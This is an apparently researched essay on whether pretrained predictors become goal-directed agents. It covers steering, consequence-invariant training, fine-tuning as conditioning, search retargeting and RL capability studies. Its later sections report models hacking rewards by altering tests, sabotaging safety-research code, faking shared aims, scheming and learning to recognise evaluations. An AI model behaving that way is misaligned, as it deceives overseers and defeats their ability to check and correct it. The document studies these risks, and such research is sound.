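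In pretraining on old text, the agent's experience fits both a small model, in which its choices affect only the calculation, and a larger one, in which they can also affect the outside world. None of its choices has ever had a visible effect outside the calculation. Engineers build computers so that a program's internal steps don't affect their surroundings, and an agent that doesn't know such effects are possible won't look for them. Cohen and Hutter argue that the small model is also much simpler, so the agent will believe it. The agent may know a lot about the outside world, since it has to predict people, but it will treat that world as something it can't affect.

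The obvious objection is that the large model takes few extra bits to specify, because a good predictor already knows about the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that this knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. An agent choosing between two actions has to work out what would follow from each, including the one it won't take. It therefore needs an extra rule for where to insert a possible action in its model of the Earth, and that rule takes bits to specify.

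This argument works well against the attention-directing agent, which cares only about the current prediction. If that agent gives the large model a probability of one in a trillion, making its prediction worse in the hope of controlling the world would be a near-certain loss for a negligible chance of gain. The argument works less well against an agent that already cares about paperclips. If the small model is true, nothing the agent does can affect the number of paperclips, so it loses nothing by acting as if the large model were true. Cohen and Hutter would say that such an agent is unlikely to arise, because training selects inner agents for helping with the current prediction and never for caring about anything later. They may be right, but then safety depends on training to prevent such an agent, because the agent's beliefs won't make it harmless.

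The argument also depends on the agent never having seen its choices affect anything outside. A chat assistant reads people's replies to what it wrote, and a coding agent sees files change after it edits them. For a system that learned from experiences like these, the small model would be wrong. Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore good for pure prediction of old text, but much weaker for most of the products that companies build from such predictors.

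### Agents inside a universal inductor's hypotheses

Anthropic capture, in which a simulated source misleads a general inductor, resembles a danger that Christiano described in 2016. He argued that some of the programs such an inductor considers would simulate universes with intelligent beings. Those beings might guess that someone was using such an inductor to make important decisions. They could output data that matched the inductor's observations for a long time, then switch to false predictions that served their interests.

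This matters only if such programs are short enough to get substantial weight. The beings would save bits by concentrating on data that people use for important decisions. If one data source in a quadrillion is worth influencing, that saves about 50 bits. But Cohen and Hutter point out that a simpler hypothesis, in which the data come from a random important source and no beings choose it, saves the same 50 bits. They also note that if the hypothesis with the beings were the better explanation, people should believe it about their own lives.

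Their reply seems persuasive, though nobody can calculate these lengths. The argument is also about an ideal inductor that can run enormous simulations. A language model with about a hundred layers can't simulate a civilisation, so at most it could reason about one.

### Training that ignores consequences

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead ask how to design training so that steering is unlikely to arise. Their proposed predictor, Q, gives probabilities for statements about the world. Training pushes it towards Pₙ, the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing a fixed set of n records. The records present most text as a claim by a particular source. If a website says the Earth is flat, for example, Q learns that the website made the claim and has to estimate separately the probability that the claim is true.

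The training has to be consequence-invariant. Informally, this means no part of it, including the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice between saved versions, may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. Q may still learn to predict the consequences of its answers, as long as training scores it only on whether those predictions are right.

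The formal definition uses a shuffle, σ, which rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities alone. Swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin is a simple example. The shuffled predictor σQ treats each event as Q treats its swapped counterpart. If ν is the probability that one training step turns one predictor into another, training is consequence-invariant when

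ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

for every such shuffle. A rule that favoured predictors for making a coin land heads would break this condition, because it would treat a predictor that brought about heads differently from its mirror image, which brought about tails.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the symmetry can and can't prevent with a counter that moves left or right along a number line, where the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that is unchanged by swapping left and right can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because it would have to push it equally towards −5. But it could steer the counter to 0, which the swap leaves in place. The protection depends on which symmetries are available, and the paper doesn't establish how many there are in realistic cases.

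### The bound and what it rests on

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor after t steps:

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

People would use Q behind a guardrail that withholds any answer Q itself predicts would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers.

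If we sort randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make a band's dangerous fraction. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion instead, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

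The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small. The paper argues that they are but measures neither.

Its case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

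But an inner optimizer would make the mistakes depend on one another, because a search for ways to harm users could produce all 10,000 from a single criterion. If one predictor in a million in some band contained a competent search of this kind, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however unlikely the same mistakes would be by chance. The bands that matter most are those with a low loss, which random networks almost never reach. Estimating R_shell therefore means estimating what share of the rare networks that predict well are dangerous. This is close to the question behind the counting arguments for scheming, and just as hard to answer.

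Consequence-invariance is the paper's main reason for expecting C_bad to be small. If training does not take consequences into account, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors, but it could still favour them indirectly. Gradient descent might find networks with a general planner more easily than equally accurate networks made of separate heuristics, and the networks with planners might more often be dangerous. If so, training would raise the dangerous share of the band without rewarding harm. The paper allows for this and suggests testing whether gradients and other quantities that influence training can predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

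Bengio and colleagues also address inner optimizers. At a loss of exactly zero, Q equals Pₙ on every query it can receive, so an optimizer inside it could not mislead anyone. Real training doesn't reach zero loss, and they argue that a dangerous optimizer would then either show up in the explanations the system writes for its answers or have to make coordinated errors that raised the loss. They accept that beliefs the system can't put into words might never appear in its explanations.

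The increase in loss could also be very small. If 1% of training queries are about safety, and a dangerous predictor answers one in a thousand of those wrongly, adding 5 nats of loss each time, its average loss rises by 0.00005 nats. Ordinary training might not correct so small an increase. The theorem wouldn't help much either, because it takes the rarity of such predictors as an input.

Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from a pretrained language model, because it has learned to continue human text without separating what people say from what is true. Ordinary pretraining on old text shares one of their main safeguards, since its loss doesn't depend on what the model's answers would cause, but it lacks the labelled records, the guardrail and the training on safety questions. Researchers could test the assumption about R_shell by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors.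 Finding many would refute the assumption, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none wouldn't prove it.

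## How fine-tuning can redirect what pretraining built

A model that can predict people who plan probably contains machinery for long-term planning, as Hubinger and colleagues argued, even if the model uses it during pretraining only to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then often rewards the model for results, such as a program that works or an answer that people like. The model might keep predicting, but for a narrower range of writers. Or the planning machinery might start choosing the model's outputs directly, by a standard unrelated to prediction.

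### Fine-tuning as a hidden prompt

A prompt gives a predictor evidence about the document it is continuing. If a page begins "The following essay won first prize", a good essay is more likely to follow. Statisticians call this conditioning, setting aside every document that doesn't fit the evidence and predicting from the rest.

Fine-tuning could have the same effect without any words in the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on example answers with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as mostly a continuation of pretraining that supplies far more evidence than a prompt could hold. They worry more when the model itself writes the examples, or when developers pick them for high scores, because then the data doesn't correspond to any real process of collecting text.

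Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, and behaves as if every prompt included an extra condition, such as "people rated what follows as helpful".

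Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers can look for a safe condition and design a reward that selects it. If training has instead produced an agent that pursues some objective, they see no reason to think changing the condition would stop the agent from pursuing it.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its base model, the version that existed before this training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the penalty turns reward training into a form of conditioning. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model writes answer x, π(x) the new model's probability and r(x) the reward. Training then maximises

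J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π, π₀),

where E is the average over answers the new model writes. KL is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same answers, and it grows as the new model moves away from the base model. The number β sets how much that movement costs. The best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J gives

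J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other choice does better.

Suppose a base model gives three answers to a question, and the best one is rare:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.39 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
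| C | 0.01 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

For β = 1, the three products are 0.60 × e¹ = 1.63, 0.39 × e² = 2.88 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55. Dividing each by their total of 5.06 gives the new probabilities. A model that always gave answer C would get a reward of 4 minus a penalty of ln 100 = 4.61, for a score of −0.61. The unchanged base model scores 1.42, and the mixture in the table scores 1.62.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. Halving β squares that factor, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

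Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the correspondence exact by asking people how likely each answer is to have some property, such as being correct, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If people give A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being correct, then with β = 1 the fine-tuned model produces them with probabilities of 0.23, 0.74 and 0.03. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for an answer from the base model once we learn that it is correct. C remains rare, despite its high rating, because the base model gave it a probability of only 1%.

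They also say that, if the theoretical result holds in practice, a penalty would be an effective way to ensure that the conditioning hypothesis is true. That seems too strong, because the formula determines a fully trained model's probabilities on the training prompts but leaves open how the network computes them. A deceptive agent that gave answers A, B and C with exactly the right probabilities would have the same J as a conditioned predictor.

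Real training also only approximates the formula. In an experiment by Gao and others, an explicit penalty on distance from the base model let models gain more measured reward at the same distance, but no more true reward. Stopping training early did about as well. Hubinger and colleagues, who cite the experiment, take it as a sign that having some limit on distance matters more than its exact form.

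### Which condition a reward selects

Even if fine-tuning only selects a condition, developers may not know which one. A reward for helpfulness could select "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". A reward for images that people find beautiful could make the model predict a more beautiful world or someone who wants the rater's approval.

Under the formula, the balance between two such conditions depends on their odds in the base model and the difference in their rewards. Suppose the base model attributes 20% of its answers to a sincere helper and 1% to a pretender. If both kinds of answer earn the same reward, the odds stay at 20 to 1 in favour of the helper however long training continues. But if the pretender flatters the raters and earns 3.5 where the helper earns 3, then with β = 0.1 the odds shift by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which puts the pretender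 ahead by about 7 to 1.

Pretraining determines which of two characters the model plays when the reward doesn't distinguish them. If the penalty for departing from the pretrained model is weak, small flaws in the reward determine the result, and such flaws are hard to avoid. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which people comparing texts agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues recommend keeping rewards within fixed limits, which caps how much fine-tuning can change any answer's odds.

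### Keeping the planner and dropping the person

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways reward training could turn a predictor into an agent. One assumes high path dependence, meaning that the order of learning matters.

At first, a model fine-tuned to be helpful predicts what a particular helpful person would write. To do so, it represents what the person wants and knows, how they plan, and habits such as getting tired or making typing errors. All of these matter in pretraining, because the loss penalises the model for failing to predict the person's errors. A reward for helpfulness doesn't increase when the model reproduces the tiredness or the typing errors. Gradient descent could therefore discard most of the simulated person and keep the planner, which would then choose the model's outputs directly.

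It is less obvious where the planner would get its goal. During pretraining the goal has to vary, because the same planner may be used to predict a con man on one page and a police officer on the next. If fine-tuning always calls for a helpful answer, the planner gets nearly the same goal every time. Training then no longer rewards the connection that supplies the current character's goal, because a fixed goal would work just as well. That fixed goal might be helping the user, but it could be any other goal that earned as much reward on the training tasks.

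Developers can make this less likely by mixing ordinary text prediction into the fine-tuning, or by penalising distance from the base model. The model then still needs its knowledge of con men and police officers. These methods work well against losing the ability to predict, but less well against a change of goal, because a network could still predict documents as well as before and pursue a fixed goal whenever it recognises a task.

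### When the condition is longer than a goal

In the other story, training settles on the simplest solution, regardless of the order in which the model learns things. The model doesn't have to store a condition given in a prompt, because the words are in the input, but a condition selected by reward has to be in the weights. A condition such as "the sort of answer that raters at this company prefer, on these topics, with these exceptions" might take hundreds of bits to specify.

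An agent with a simple long-term goal could save most of those bits by using its knowledge of the world to work out what would earn reward. Pretraining didn't offer this saving, since the goal of predicting text already takes few bits to specify.

Mixing in text prediction does little to prevent this, because an agent that wants to survive training will also predict text well. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the conditioning hypothesis is much more likely to hold if path dependence is high, since training then starts from an actual predictor.

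Robert Kirk's objection applies here too, since an honest model could refer to what it has already learned about these raters instead of specifying the condition in full. Fine-tuning is also brief compared with pretraining, so a complete reorganisation around the shortest goal looks less likely than a small change to the pretrained model.

### Redirecting a search on purpose

If reward training can accidentally give a planner a new goal, people might be able to do it deliberately. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this "retarget the search". Researchers would find the network's search process and its internal concept of something they want, such as what the user intends, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

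Wentworth's proposal to redirect a network's search assumes that the network has a usable concept of the intended target and a general-purpose search that accepts different goals. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express in the network's terms than "human values". He also expects that researchers would need to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search could cause trouble. The method would remove uncertainty about the inner objective, but people would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

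One commenter doubted that a model's goal would be separable from its search. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so its search must consist mostly of proposing a few good ones, and the heuristics it uses to do that may be specific to the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle be used to have as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning, so it would need new ones.

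Wentworth replied that some heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a useful guide for getting between any two points. He added that people can work on finding housing for 13 guests one week and shipping books abroad another. When the first commenter asked what there was to redirect in a system that keeps setting itself new subgoals, Wentworth answered that researchers should change only the "outermost call", the top-level goal that all the subgoals serve.

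This exchange also bears on accidental redirection. The commenter asked why, if a fixed top-level goal works so well, gradient descent wouldn't already have installed one with reward as the target. A text predictor seems easier to redirect this way than Stockfish, because it has to plan on behalf of characters with very different aims. But the look-ahead that researchers have found in language models so far is piecemeal. If a model has no general planner, reinforcement learning can't redirect one, though it might assemble one from these pieces.

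### Whether reward training adds new abilities

If reward training only selects among answers the base model would already write, then asking the base model many times should produce the same answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark, mostly in mathematics. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

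The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

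Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 21%. With 128 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the easy problem and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one, so its average pass@128 is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90% and lowers it on the hard one to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@128 falls to 50%.

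Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid steps. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two problems.

All this favours selection, but it isn't the conditioning that the formula describes. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula turns a success rate of p into

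p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p),

which is higher than p unless p is 0 or 1. With β = 1, a rate of 2% becomes 5.3%. Ideal conditioning would therefore never make a problem harder to solve, whereas the real training made some problems practically unsolvable.

Limited sampling probably explains part of the loss. Training used eight attempts per problem, and a method that works 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Updates from other problems also change the same weights in the meantime. Using 32 attempts helped slightly, but the base model still came out ahead in the end. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. That coefficient is so small that the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties. If it acted like β in the formula, a reward of 1 could still multiply an answer's odds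 by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

The study used models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so it doesn't establish a limit for later systems. Yue and colleagues thought that larger-scale training, or training with many rounds of interaction, might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order can already take a model beyond what its base model can do.

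### Old steps under new control

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with the base models they came from. They grouped the sentences each reasoning model wrote while thinking into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would make the base model take that step.

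Next, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. They intervene only when the two models would choose different next tokens. They then use the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step is due, and steer the base model toward that kind of step.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model, with a push on about 5 to 12% of tokens. On GSM8K, the largest base model scored 69.5%, its hybrid scored 95.5% and the reasoning model scored 97.2%. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning (distillation), the hybrid closed 11% of the gap on average.

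Control experiments on two of the reward-trained pairs support this reading. The full method closed about 77% of the gap for both. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base models perform worse than they did unaided. The hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which determines when to apply the directions and produced the output used to train them. But a few directions applied occasionally couldn't contain the answers, so the base models must already have been able to carry out the steps.

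This is good evidence that training selected existing reasoning steps, but it tells us much less about objectives, because reinforcement learning added the part that decides what to do next. Giving an existing planner a new top-level goal would also be a small change that left the individual steps alone. Venhoff and colleagues mention work in which a very small add-on to the weights recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from reasoning training. That result fits a redirected search as well as a selected condition.

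Yue and colleagues also found that distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not, even though distillation trains a model to predict text with the ordinary next-token loss. A model can therefore learn new methods while its training goal stays the same, and it could also use old methods for a new goal.

### Learned cheating and what comes with it

Experiments on reward hacking are more directly relevant to goals. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check its program.

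In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a team at Anthropic used extra training documents or a prompt to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the team asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehavior remained in agentic tasks.

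Another of the team's results suggests that this reflects selection rather than a new and hostile objective. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

The conditioning hypothesis explains well why permission to cheat makes a difference. Suppose the base model assigns a 1% probability to an AI character being dishonest, and that dishonest characters cheat on 90% of tasks and honest ones on 1%. A single case of forbidden cheating raises the probability of a dishonest character from 1% to 48%. If the instructions allow cheating and honest characters then also cheat 90% of the time, cheating is no evidence of dishonesty, and the probability stays at 1%. This doesn't rule out a new objective, since permission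 might also change which motive training strengthens. A dishonest character is still a concern, because a predictor that models it well will produce its plans, and in an agentic task software carries them out.

Later work suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends heavily on the setup. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of the effect with open models and tools. When training included a certain penalty, the model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described solving the problem honestly. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the hack, and the wider misalignment was greater. This fits selection if writing about cheating gives the model evidence of what sort of character it is. But the reasoning might just make existing bad intentions easier to act on.

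In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat reliably and kept cheating in new tasks with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both models also sought reward more often than before, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

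Of the experiments so far, this one best supports the view that training gave the models a new objective. A search for whatever earns reward should carry over to differently structured tasks, unlike a collection of memorised tricks. Alternatively, training may have selected a character who cuts corners on coding tasks but is otherwise decent. The contrast with Anthropic's result is some evidence for this explanation, because Anthropic started from a pretrained model, while these models had already been fine-tuned and had a well-established assistant character. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering the models a way to earn reward that no corner-cutting programmer would think of.

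EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* examined whether fine-tuning on examples of cheating taught models new cheats. The training mostly made them more reliable at cheats they could already find when asked to look, though two models managed a cheat called "mock functionality replacement" only after fine-tuning. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS did so in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. This is mostly selection among existing abilities, as in mathematics, though the training here used examples rather than rewards.

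### Which motivations reward training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the reward instead of the base model. They ask which patterns inside a model lead to behaviour that makes training strengthen those same patterns. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. In this simplified setting, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

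| Motivation | What it aims at | If developers openly offer reward for bad behaviour | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or having influence once in use | A reward-seeker accepts; an influence-seeker refuses, to avoid being changed | Probably keeps following whatever pressures resemble training |
| Scheming | A long-term result that influence would help to bring about | Refuses, to protect its chances | Tries to gain power |
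| A kludge | Many narrow things, such as passing tests or pleasing the reward model | Depends on which habit the offer triggers | Varies with the mixture, and may look much like training |

The table leaves out the goal the developers wanted, because it usually earns slightly less reward. If one test in twenty is wrong, an agent that writes correct programs fails that test, while an agent that wants to pass tests writes whatever will pass. Developers can fix the tests, or they can change the instructions so that the rewarded behaviour is what they asked for, as Anthropic's team did by permitting the cheating.

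On this account, training won't necessarily find the best-rewarded motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to Bayesian updating, where the result depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence, and they think pretraining still strongly influences current models. Many models probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. In the penalised-reward formula, those cheats had too low a base probability to appear in the samples. The influence of imitation should weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, so a model could be well described as a conditioned predictor early in fine-tuning but not later.

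Mallen and Shlegeris also expect variety in the training tasks to favour general motives such as reward-seeking or scheming. A kludge of separate habits can do very well if developers use only a few kinds of reward, since one habit for each kind is enough. In a new kind of task, a model with no suitable habit may still know what would earn reward, and training then strengthens whatever part of the model acts on that knowledge. This is a good argument about long and varied agentic training, but it applies much less to reinforcement pretraining, where a model can earn reward only by predicting fixed text better.

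Mallen and Shlegeris define motivations by behaviour and make no claim about mechanisms, so their account is compatible with both the conditioning hypothesis and a new objective. A predictor imitating an eager programmer and a search aimed at passing tests would count as having the same motivation if they made the same choices. Motivations in this sense can also depend on context, as characters do. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Claude 3 Opus schemed, in rare cases, to protect animal welfare in conversations about animals and to protect its own harmlessness in certain others.

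Developers also select models by testing them before release and retraining them if they dislike the results. This works against a reward-seeker that accepts an open offer to misbehave, but less well against a schemer, because passing the tests serves its goal of being released. If developers keep retraining until the tests look good, they may end up with a model that has learned to recognise tests.

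A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), warns against inferring a model's motive just from the fact that it cheats. The model may want reward, want to appear successful, be following a set of narrow habits, or be carrying out a longer plan. All four can look the same in training, but a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward when they became available, while a model following narrow habits probably wouldn't.

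The post also acknowledges that the account leaves out how a model's reflection on its own aims affects them, which might matter more than reward. Culture and evolution both strongly shape people's motives, and the post predicts something similar for AI systems once they can keep memories and share ideas with one another. Their motives could then keep changing after training ends.
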